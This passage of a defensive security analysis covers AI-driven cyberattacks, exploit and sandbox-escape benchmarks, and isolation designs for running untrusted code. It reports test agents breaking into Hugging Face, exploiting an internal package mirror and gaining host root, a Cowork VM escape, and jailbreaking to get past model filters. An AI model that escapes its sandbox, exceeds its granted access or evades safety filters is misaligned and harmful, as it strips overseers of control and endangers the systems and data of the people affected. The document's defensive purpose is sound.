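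Many exploits that people write with AI do not work. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of non-functional exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check them. Google's count of zero-day exploits rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but the count does not separate those written with AI.

Several groups use ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), instead of building their own. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said that various attackers had used the tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. It added that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill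 run complex operations against several targets at once. The alert is useful support for the vendors' accounts because the FBI has no detection product to sell.

*Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked further campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found that agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking AWS credentials in December, and that related attacks obtained cloud credentials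 at two other companies.

Google and Sysdig differ on how autonomous attacks have become. In July, Sysdig described JADEPUFFER as an operation that a model drove from end to end. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that in mid-November Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge only in the next three to six months. Much of the difference is that Google was referring to sophisticated attacks, while Clark says none of JADEPUFFER's techniques were sophisticated. Sysdig also could not see how the attacker had configured the agent, or how much a person had chosen beforehand. The test agent that broke into Hugging Face in July is a separate case because no criminal was directing it.

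### Old weaknesses and new speed

Almost all of these attacks got in through known weaknesses. The marimo and Langflow flaws were already public when Sysdig recorded the attacks on them, and exploit_agent works from flaws that a vendor has just fixed. JADEPUFFER relied on default passwords and a signing key that anyone could look up. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". Google's two-factor bypass is the clearest exception, though it required a stolen password.

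The same article describes an attack on an agent platform in which no model had to choose the steps. A North Korean group altered a Claude Code settings file so that starting the agent also downloaded a backdoor. The file is part of the code-execution feature, so the threat model should include it and everyone who can change it.

Agents have changed what happens after the break-in. A conventional script follows a fixed order and tends to stop, or fall back on a prepared alternative, when something unexpected happens. The agents in Sysdig's cases read the unexpected result and wrote something to suit it, in one case within 31 seconds. Clark says, "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI," and argues that this reduces the work attacks require more than it extends what attackers can do, because an engineer no longer has to prepare for each new target. Trying every old vulnerability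 against every neglected server also comes to require almost no work.

An unusual or undocumented internal system used to give its owner some protection, because an intruder had to work out what it was. On 10 May, nothing on the bastion showed what the database was for, yet the attacker was copying its tables within two minutes of logging in. The data-analysis company should therefore not count obscure table names in its warehouse, or an internal service that only its engineers know about, as protection. It should assume that an intruder will find any credential that running code can read and work out what it opens.

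## How much skill, speed and money to assume in the attacker

In the intrusions recorded so far, attackers have mostly used old flaws and default passwords. A threat model also has to cover what they could do if they spent more. The best evidence for that comes from controlled tests, which measure how often an AI model's attack works, how long it takes and what it costs.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

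Exploiting a flaw in a program is a separate job from finding it. Many flaws only crash the program until somebody works out how to use them to run code of their choosing, which has traditionally taken a specialist. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents do the exploitation step on its own.

The researchers built 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. There are 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has one two-hour attempt to build an exploit that fetches a secret value only unauthorised code could reach. A second AI model checks that the agent used the intended flaw. For the main results, the researchers turned off the AI vendors' safety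 filters and the target software's standard defences.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, solved 157 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, the older GPT-5.4 solved 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes and cost $23 on average, but an attacker also pays for the failures. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task and about $31,000 in total, or about $259 for each working exploit. GPT-5.4 cost $423 per exploit by the same calculation.

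The researchers then reran the successful tasks with the standard defences on. One of these randomises where a program's code and data sit in memory, so that an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. If an attempt costs the same with or without the defences, they raised GPT-5.5's price per exploit from $259 to nearly $1,500. That helps the defender, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

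Agents often reached the secret through a flaw other than the one in the task. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of the 210 tasks in which it obtained the secret. Some of the other flaws may already have been known, since the tasks use old versions of the software. In a few runs, though, the agent decided that the given flaw was unusable and looked for another.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym and a second benchmark, ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, created at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, the model receives a patch for a V8 flaw and has to exploit the unpatched version. An attacker who reads a vendor's security update is in the same position. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the same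 tools, though one succeeded on two flaws with custom tools. The scoring replays each exploit with memory laid out differently, so a single lucky run does not count. For one flaw, where the public exploits worked only sometimes, Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one attempt before somebody notices.

Those figures are from May. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, which would be about 380 tasks. The comparison with Mythos Preview's 157 is rough because OpenAI may have allowed more than a single two-hour attempt. The model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. That score is the better guide to a flaw that a vendor fixed last week, because public analyses of older flaws may have been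 in the model's training data.

OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident, in which its test agents broke into Hugging Face, that 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model after many attempts. At least one model has solved each of the other 700, compared with 239 solved across all the runs in the May paper, although the two counts may use different criteria. Some of the 198 may have no solution, because Wang and colleagues do not have a known exploit for every task.

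### Breaking into a whole network

An attacker on a real network must first find the flaws and then combine them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an attack on a weakly defended range in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI did not plant a route through the network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

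On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, its hardened cyber range. Each model started with a machine on the network and no login, and had to gain administrative control of the target company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest as 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even at that rate an attacker would seldom need a third attempt.

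Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI also had to disable a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. The models had 15 hours to experiment undisturbed, whereas on a monitored network each experiment could have given them away.

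A router error also let the models pose as machines on the internal network, so they started with more access than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". That is a reason for most companies to discount the result, but less so for an agent platform, which routinely runs strangers' code on an internal machine.

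Real products with full defences are harder to exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to which challenges it can solve.

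### Getting hold of a capable model

Most criminals can't switch off a vendor's safeguards as Wang and colleagues did. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

Attackers can get round the filters by disguising the request, which is known as jailbreaking, or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without filters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations in December that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. He expects them to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. That forecast is uncertain, because AISI warned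 in an earlier report that its measurements of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps. Cheng and colleagues forecast in May that models of Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within six to twelve months.

A threat model usually has to last about a year, so one written in December 2026 should assume attackers with GPT-6 Astra's skill and no filter, even if few have that today.

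### What a thousand tries buy

Many of these success rates describe a single attempt, but an attacker with a model can make a thousand. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of success and the tries are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. At $2 a try, the attacker spends $2,000 and gets five successes on average, at $400 each.

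The weak point is the assumption that tries are independent. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over many platforms. One in ten has a flaw that the model can exploit, and each try there works 5% of the time. The rest have no such flaw. A single try against a random platform still works 0.5% of the time, but 1,000 tries against that platform have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, because every try fails if the flaw is absent. If the attacker instead tries 1,000 different platforms once each, the chance of at least one success is back to 99.3%. Repetition therefore helps criminals who don't care whom they hit more than those who want one particular company.

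Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 ExploitGym tasks in its first half hour and almost none in the next five and a half hours, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after the two-hour mark. In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, repeated tries helped, but less than independent tries would have. An attack that works 0.1% of the time would have a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Anthropic measured 5% to 6%, even though the attacker could adapt. This suggests that some later tries repeated earlier failures, though rounding in the 0.1% may explain part of the gap.

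Defenders can deliberately make an attacker's attempts depend on one another. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk, so an attacker's failures can make later attempts less likely to work. The data-analysis company could do something similar. Each of its customers runs code about ten times a day, so 1,000 attempts from one account would equal 100 days of normal use and would stand out if made in a single afternoon.

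Attackers can avoid this by practising elsewhere. If the sandbox consists of open-source components, they can build a copy, make their thousand tries there and use only the working exploit on the live service. They can also buy a customer account and test which hidden instructions the agent follows before sending them to the real target in a supplier's spreadsheet. The company will see only the tries made on its own systems.

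### Friction controls and hard barriers

The example with ten platforms gives a formula. Let q be the chance that a platform has any path the attacker's model could find, and p the chance that one try works if such a path exists. After n tries, the chance of success is q × (1 - (1 - p)^n). This approaches q as n grows but never exceeds it.

A friction control makes an attack slower or more tedious but still possible, so it lowers p or makes each try more expensive. A hard barrier blocks every path unless the barrier itself has a flaw, so it lowers q. The table starts with q at 10% and p at 5%, then cuts one of them to a tenth of its starting value.

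| Control added | Success after 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Friction control (p falls to 0.5%) | 0.5% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| Hard barrier (q falls to 1%) | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The two controls gave about the same protection against an attacker who could make only ten attempts. This helps to explain why so many existing defences work by slowing attackers down, which was effective when each attempt took a skilled person an afternoon.

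In the worked example, the friction controls include obscure table names, a blocklist of commands and randomised memory addresses. In some ExploitGym runs, the agent got past the randomisation by repeatedly guessing part of an address until it succeeded. The hard barriers would be a sandbox with no route to the internet, a run that never holds the warehouse token, and a separate kernel for each customer's code. Friction is still worth having because it raises the attacker's costs and gives the company time to notice the attack, but the team should not rely on it to protect anything a patient attacker must never reach.

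A barrier's flaw can be in a system that nobody thought of as part of the barrier. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package mirror, and in under three weeks they found at least three previously unknown flaws in it. They looked partly because of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks. The agents had turned the mirror into an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. When they could not solve a task as intended, they turned to the systems around it. An attacker who meets a sound barrier will probably do the same, so if the sandbox is strong, the company should expect attackers to turn to its preview service.

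### How much has changed

People disagree about what these results mean. OpenAI calls the abilities its agents showed in July "a critical shift in the security landscape". It argues that defenders can no longer assume that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention. Its agents worked on many tasks at once, shared what they found, and combined credentials, permissions and flaws into attack routes that nobody would notice when checking each weakness separately.

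The best-argued reply is SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry from an organisation that trains security staff. Its writer considers the July techniques mundane, since older break-ins also involved exposed credentials and escapes through neighbouring services. The writer argues that AI is changing the speed, scale and cost of attacks, but not how they fundamentally work, and recommends the established defences of isolating whatever executes code, limiting credentials and monitoring the accounts that machines use. The writer also notes that OpenAI was describing its own product, and that a company's warnings about its model's power can also serve as marketing.

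In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Tom Lovell of the IT services company Infinity Group agrees with Google's John Hultquist that AI mostly speeds up attacks on familiar weaknesses. The article reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

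Parts of the diary's argument are out of date. It relied on the strongest models solving roughly 10% to 20% of exploitation tasks, and GPT-6 Astra has since more than doubled that on ExploitGym. There is also less reason now to suspect marketing. Hugging Face described the break-in five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible, and AISI, which has no model to sell, has since reported a steeper rise in ability. Old containment failures explain only part of the Zero Energy result. The router error was one such failure, but AISI's specialists had reviewed the network's design for weaknesses, and the models still had to do original research to get through it.

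The two sides hardly differ on what defenders should do. OpenAI says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. The two sides still dispute whether a large enough fall in cost amounts to a new kind of threat, and the answer depends on the control. Cheaper attempts barely affect a sandbox that has no route out, but they can defeat a defence that relied on attackers not finding it worth their time. The sceptics are therefore right about which controls to choose, but a company whose defences mostly just slow attackers down is in far more danger than it was two years ago, even if attackers invent nothing new.

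Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh said only the urgency of the recommended measures is new. Haigh also said that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided, and it tells organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

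### The profile for the data-analysis company

The attacker profile should be specific, and short enough for engineers to remember when they argue about a control. People can use "a sophisticated attacker" to justify any control or none, and every control looks equally useless against an attacker with unlimited powers.

| Attribute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Starting position | Has a customer account, or controls text in a file that a customer uploads |
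| Knowledge | Knows the platform's design, including its controls |
| Practice | Tests variants on a private copy and uses only the best on the live service |
| Scale | Runs many attempts at once, with $10,000 to spend on AI models |
| Stamina | Works for 15 hours or more without a person directing it |
| Known flaws | Has a working exploit within a day of a published patch |
| Unknown flaws | Sometimes finds a zero-day, most likely in a supporting service |
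| Limits | Still needs a reachable path, a credential or a flaw |

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, and the assumption is also realistic for agent platforms. A hostile customer can ask the agent to describe its own environment, and the JADEPUFFER intruder worked out unfamiliar systems as it went.

The attacker's budget is a judgement. A budget of $10,000 buys about 290 attempts to write an exploit at GPT-5.5's average price in ExploitGym, or about 60 attacks on a network like Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A company that holds more valuable data should assume a larger budget. Raising it to $100,000 would matter for each friction control but hardly at all for the hard barriers, so a team that can't agree on a budget can start with the barriers.

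The one-day assumption for patches rests on several results. ExploitGym's successful runs averaged under an hour, but those agents began with an input that triggered the flaw, and an attacker who has only the patch must find such an input first. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on recent flaws, so a given patch will often not yield an exploit. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to write one. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found a public exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362), adapted it to the machine they were on and took control of that machine. If the data-analysis company updates its machines every Sunday, they remain exposed for six days after a kernel fix published on a Monday, and customers run code 120,000 times in those six days. The NCSC advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours.

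The team should assume that attackers will sometimes have zero-days. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. It still failed every Elite challenge in Irregular's tests. The team should therefore plan for any single component to fail, and treat the simultaneous failure of several unrelated ones as much less likely. Supporting services deserve the most suspicion because they usually get less scrutiny than a browser or a kernel.

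The attacker profile needs a date and a review schedule. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have since beaten those projections. A review every six months would be reasonable, with an extra one whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

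The last row of the table sets out the team's work. In the worked example, a hostile program's reachable path is the package mirror, the credential is the warehouse token, and the most dangerous flaw would be in the kernel that the program's run shares with other customers' runs. Mythos Preview solved 12 of the 193 kernel tasks in ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 solved 22. With standard defences on, they solved three and eight respectively. Kernel tasks were the hardest for any model in May, and the security of a platform that puts several customers on one kernel depends on those tasks staying hard.

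## Separating the code from the machine it runs on

Kernel flaws matter because a program needs the kernel for almost everything except calculating with data already in its own memory. To open a file, start another program or send anything over a network, it has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the work. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the kernel code behind them runs with complete control of the machine. A program that can trigger a flaw in that code may gain the same control.

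Isolation technologies differ mainly in which software receives these calls. This determines which component must have a flaw for code to escape, and it accounts for much of the slowdown, memory use and incompatibility that isolation introduces.

### One file request under five designs

Suppose a customer of the data-analysis company uploads a hostile file, and the code in that run tries to open another customer's file.

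The lightest design runs the code as an ordinary process on the host, restricted by two Linux features, seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so a policy can forbid loading new kernel modules, for example. It can't filter by file name, because the call passes only the memory address of the name. Landlock can restrict which files the code uses. A process gives the kernel a list of folders that it and its child processes may use, and none of them can widen the list afterwards. The kernel then refuses requests for files outside those folders. But the host's kernel still handles hostile requests, so a flaw in any kernel function that the filter permits could let the code escape.

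A container hides the file using a kernel feature called namespaces, which gives the process its own view of files, other programs and the network. A call to open the file fails as if the file did not exist. Docker also applies a seccomp filter by default. The call still goes to the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can again be enough for an attacker to escape. The container runtime, the program that sets containers up, is another way out because it runs with high privileges and has had flaws of its own. A careless configuration can also let an attacker out, as with the exposed Docker socket in the intrusion of 29 May.

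gVisor, which Google develops, puts a substitute kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. It intercepts the call, looks for the file among those it has been given for this run, and answers without passing the request on. To do its own work, gVisor makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel, and a seccomp filter holds it to that set. An attacker therefore usually needs a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach. The price is that programs making many system calls run more slowly, and some tools fail because gVisor doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

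In a microVM the code has a real Linux kernel to itself, called the guest kernel. If the code tries to open another customer's file, the guest kernel handles the call and finds nothing, because the file isn't on its virtual disk. Control passes to the host only when the guest kernel needs hardware, for example to read a block from the disk, which a small host program called a virtual machine monitor does for it. Firecracker, a monitor Amazon built for its cloud services, offers the guest only a handful of simple devices. To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to take over the guest kernel and then exploit a flaw in the monitor, the host's virtualization code or the processor. Almost all Linux software works in a microVM, but the host must support hardware virtualization, which many rented cloud machines don't offer.

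WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, designed for web browsers, that has no instruction for making system calls. A WebAssembly program can call only the functions that its host application supplies, so if the application supplies none for opening files, the program cannot open them. A runtime translates the instructions into machine code and adds checks that keep the program inside its own block of memory. Code can escape if the translation is flawed or if a supplied function does more than it should. The main drawback is compatibility, because someone has to compile each library for WebAssembly. Volunteers have done this for the most popular Python data libraries but not for most packages with compiled parts.

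| Design | What must be flawed for code to get out | Start-up time | Extra memory | What may not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp and Landlock | The host's kernel | About 6 ms | Almost none | Tools whose folders the policy forgot |
| Container | The host's kernel, the runtime or the configuration | About 300 ms | A few MB | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel | About 200 ms | Tens of MB | Tools that rely on unusual kernel features |
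| MicroVM | The guest kernel, then the monitor or the host's virtualization code | About 100 ms | About 5 MB, plus the guest's own kernel and memory | Hosts without hardware virtualization |
| WebAssembly | The runtime or a supplied function | Under 1 ms for a small program | Very little | Libraries nobody has compiled for it |

The first four start-up times come from a comparison in *Sandlock*. Its own experiments timed only Sandlock and Docker, so the gVisor and microVM figures are rough. The 5 MB figure is Amazon's design limit for Firecracker itself. A hosted service has little reason to choose on speed, because a language model typically takes several seconds to write the code and a user would not notice another tenth of a second.

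### How well containers hold against AI agents

Open-source agents and developer tools usually isolate code in containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, tested whether models could get out of them. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each containing one known weakness. The model gets a command line inside a container and must read a file on the machine outside. It is told that the goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. Each task runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

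Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. The easiest involve configuration mistakes, such as an exposed Docker socket or a writable folder shared from the host. In the first round of results, published in March 2026, the strongest models escaped comfortably at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, which includes three older kernel flaws and two flaws in a container runtime, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5, including two that required the most difficult kernel exploits. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

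Within two months the researchers had to update the paper because Claude Mythos Preview, given a much larger allowance of computation, had solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of 90 attempts, each time by crashing the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because on a real platform it would end the attack and attract attention. An attacker who rehearses on a private copy, as assumed in the data-analysis company's profile, could cause most of these crashes there without being noticed.

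Every container in the benchmark has a planted weakness, so the results don't show how often a model could escape from one that is patched and properly configured. The kernel exploit that OpenAI's agents adapted on 19 July (CVE-2026-53362) is closer to that case. The agents already controlled a container that ran Artifactory, the package mirror. OpenAI reports that the exploit gave them root (Linux administrator) access to the host. From there they gained administrative control of the cluster, the group of machines the host belonged to. SecurityWeek notes that this was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face.

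Nobody had planted that flaw. According to Falcon Internet, an internet services company, exploiting it requires only the ability to run code on the machine and open a UDP socket, a common kind of network connection that many containers allow. A seccomp filter that refused UDP sockets would have blocked the exploit. The data-analysis runs could work under such a filter if their few permitted connections used another protocol. The filter would not protect against future flaws in functions that the code needs.

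The container that failed belonged to a supporting service. A company could give every customer's run its own microVM and still suffer the same escape if its package mirror ran in a container beside other services. On 20 July OpenAI required microVM sandboxes for all research workloads that had been using the container system, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment.

Two agents also independently gained root inside the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent broke through the virtual machine to the host. The second agent got out through the mirror instead. This is only weak evidence that virtual machines can contain agents, because the mirror was an easier target and the agents may never have tried to reach the host. Marchand and colleagues left virtual machine escapes out of their benchmark, so it doesn't test this. They cite NCSC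 advice that treats a virtual machine as the bare minimum and recommends a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

### What a virtual machine protects when it shares the host's files

An agent on a user's own computer is only useful if it can work on the user's files, which a virtual machine normally can't access. The usual solution is a shared folder. The documentation for crosvm, an open-source virtual machine monitor, describes one in which a file placed in the guest's copy appears on the host, and vice versa. Because the folder is a permitted path between the guest and the host, the protection depends on which files are in it and what controls access to it.

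Claude Cowork uses this arrangement. In May 2026 Anthropic described a virtual machine that shared the user's chosen workspace and one settings folder, and wrote that "nothing else on the host is visible". On 23 July the company Accomplish AI published a finding that it calls SharedRoot. *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the computer without asking for permission.

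The program that manages Cowork's virtual machine gave it read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, but only root inside the virtual machine could use that access. The agent's commands ran as an ordinary user under a seccomp filter and could access only the connected folder. However, a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary user become root and so gain access to the rest of the Mac's files.

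The agent went from ordinary user to root inside the guest, but it did not break the virtual machine itself. Apple's virtualization software had no known part in the failure, and the shared folder worked as configured. On the Mac, the agent had the access of the logged-in user rather than an administrator, which is still enough to take SSH keys and cloud credentials. Write access is more dangerous, because a changed shell startup file would run on the Mac the next time the user opened a terminal.

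Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people were running Cowork locally on Macs. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a direct fix. The version released afterwards avoids the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default. Anyone who runs Cowork locally remains exposed unless they harden the setup, for example by restricting which files the virtual machine shares. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that the weakness is in Linux rather than in Cowork, and that installing the Linux fix resolves it.

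Anthropic is right about where the bug was. But a main reason to use a virtual machine is to protect the host from bugs in the guest's kernel, and this design lost that protection by relying on the guest's kernel to hide the user's files. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that the affected part of Linux regularly produces similar flaws, so an update fixes one and leaves the design exposed to the next. His argument is stronger, but it would no longer hold if the virtual machine shared only the folders the user had connected, because root access in the guest would then give an attacker nothing on the host that the agent didn't already have.

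The security company Pluto Security had reached a similar view of the design by reverse-engineering Cowork. It found that the control program inside the virtual machine ran as root with its hardening options off, and concluded that the virtual machine was the security boundary. That makes every restriction enforced by the guest a friction control, and the protection of the Mac's files depended on one.

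Cowork on Windows had a different problem. *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the company Armadin ran commands as root inside the virtual machine and removed its network restrictions. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the user's computer. That answer is more persuasive here than for the Mac, because Armadin's attacker started outside the sandbox and already had much of the user's access, whereas Accomplish AI's agent started inside it.

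Anthropic advises administrators to share the folders people work in rather than the home folder, which holds SSH keys and startup files. It warns that Claude can still read a home folder marked read-only.

### Decisions for the data-analysis company

The company can now choose, and the order of the decisions matters because each one reduces how much depends on the next.

The company should first make sure that no two customers' code ever shares a kernel. This rules out plain containers, which share the host's kernel. Giving each run its own microVM meets the requirement, and gVisor is a reasonable second choice where the company's cloud provider doesn't offer hardware virtualization. WebAssembly would be hard to use because customers' questions call for many different Python packages. The package mirror and the preview service also need their own virtual machines.

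MicroVMs add little delay and need modest hardware. Starting 20,000 a day at 100 milliseconds each adds about 33 minutes of waiting, spread across all customers. If every run lasted two minutes and they all fell within eight working hours, about 83 would run at once. At 2 GB of memory each, they would need around 170 GB, which one large server can supply. Engineering is the larger expense, because somebody has to build and maintain guest images and find out why a microVM failed to start. Anthropic found that any failure during the virtual machine's start-up made Cowork unusable. It moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. The company's orchestrator and sandbox already divide the work this way.

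Nothing from the host should be visible inside the microVM. That rules out shared folders, the Docker socket and any other channel through which a program can send commands to the host. The orchestrator can copy a customer's files onto a fresh virtual disk before the run starts. Getting the report out needs more care, because if the host's kernel mounted a disk that hostile code had written, it would parse the attacker's data with full privileges. It is safer for the guest to send the finished report as a size-limited stream of bytes, which the host stores without opening.

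Each run then gets a new microVM, which the company destroys afterwards, even between consecutive questions from the same customer. Otherwise a hostile file could leave behind a program that falsifies later answers or collects the data from every later upload. The company can avoid most of the start-up delay by keeping a few unused microVMs ready, provided that none serves two runs. The drawback for customers is that an analysis with several steps must save its intermediate results and load them again. The company could instead let one conversation keep its microVM for a short time, as OpenAI does with its hosted containers, and accept that a hostile file can then affect the rest of that conversation.

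Inside the microVM, the code should still run as an ordinary user with a seccomp filter. An attacker who becomes root in the guest can reach more of the guest's kernel and devices, which makes it easier to attack the monitor. These restrictions are worth having as long as the host's security doesn't depend on them.

### A deadline for patches

Patching comes last because exploits now sometimes arrive before the patch does. Four cases from 2026 show how little time there was.

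| Flaw | Software | What followed publication |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31431 | Linux kernel | Public exploit the same day |
| CVE-2026-46331 | Linux kernel | Public exploit a day later |
| CVE-2026-39987 | marimo notebook server | First attacks in under 10 hours |
| PraisonAI authentication flaw | Agent framework | First probe after 3 hours and 44 minutes |

The first of these, Copy Fail, had been in Linux for about nine years. According to *Cyber Threat Brief* (2026), its exploit worked on every major Linux distribution and could cross container boundaries, and the distributions were still rolling out fixes the next day. No patching deadline would have protected a platform that ran several customers on one kernel. The marimo figure comes from Sysdig, as reported in Zero Day Diary's *Hackers exploit Marimo flaw to deploy NKAbuse malware from Hugging Face* (2026). The dates for the second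 kernel flaw are less certain because they come from an automatically compiled timeline in ThreatCluster's *SharedRoot Vulnerability Allows Claude Cowork AI to Escape Sandbox on macOS*. If they are right, the exploit had been public for 36 days when Accomplish AI published its finding about Cowork.

A published description of a weakness may help an attacker's model exploit it. When Marchand and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had, its success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled, but GPT-5's hardly changed.

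The attacker profile assumes a working exploit within a day of a patch, so the company has to install patches in less than a day. Twelve hours would be a reasonable target for software that customers' code can reach directly, though about 10,000 runs would still use the old version. MicroVMs make that target achievable by reducing the amount of software that needs urgent patches. Customers' code can reach the guest kernel, the monitor and the host's virtualization code, but it can't reach most of the host's kernel, so most fixes to it can wait for the weekly update.

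The guest kernel is the easiest to patch. Every run starts from a stored image, so replacing the image updates all later runs, and runs already in progress finish within minutes. To update a host, the company stops sending it work, waits for its current runs to end and restarts it. The team should rehearse this, and also decide in advance who may pause all code execution when an exploit is public and no fix exists.

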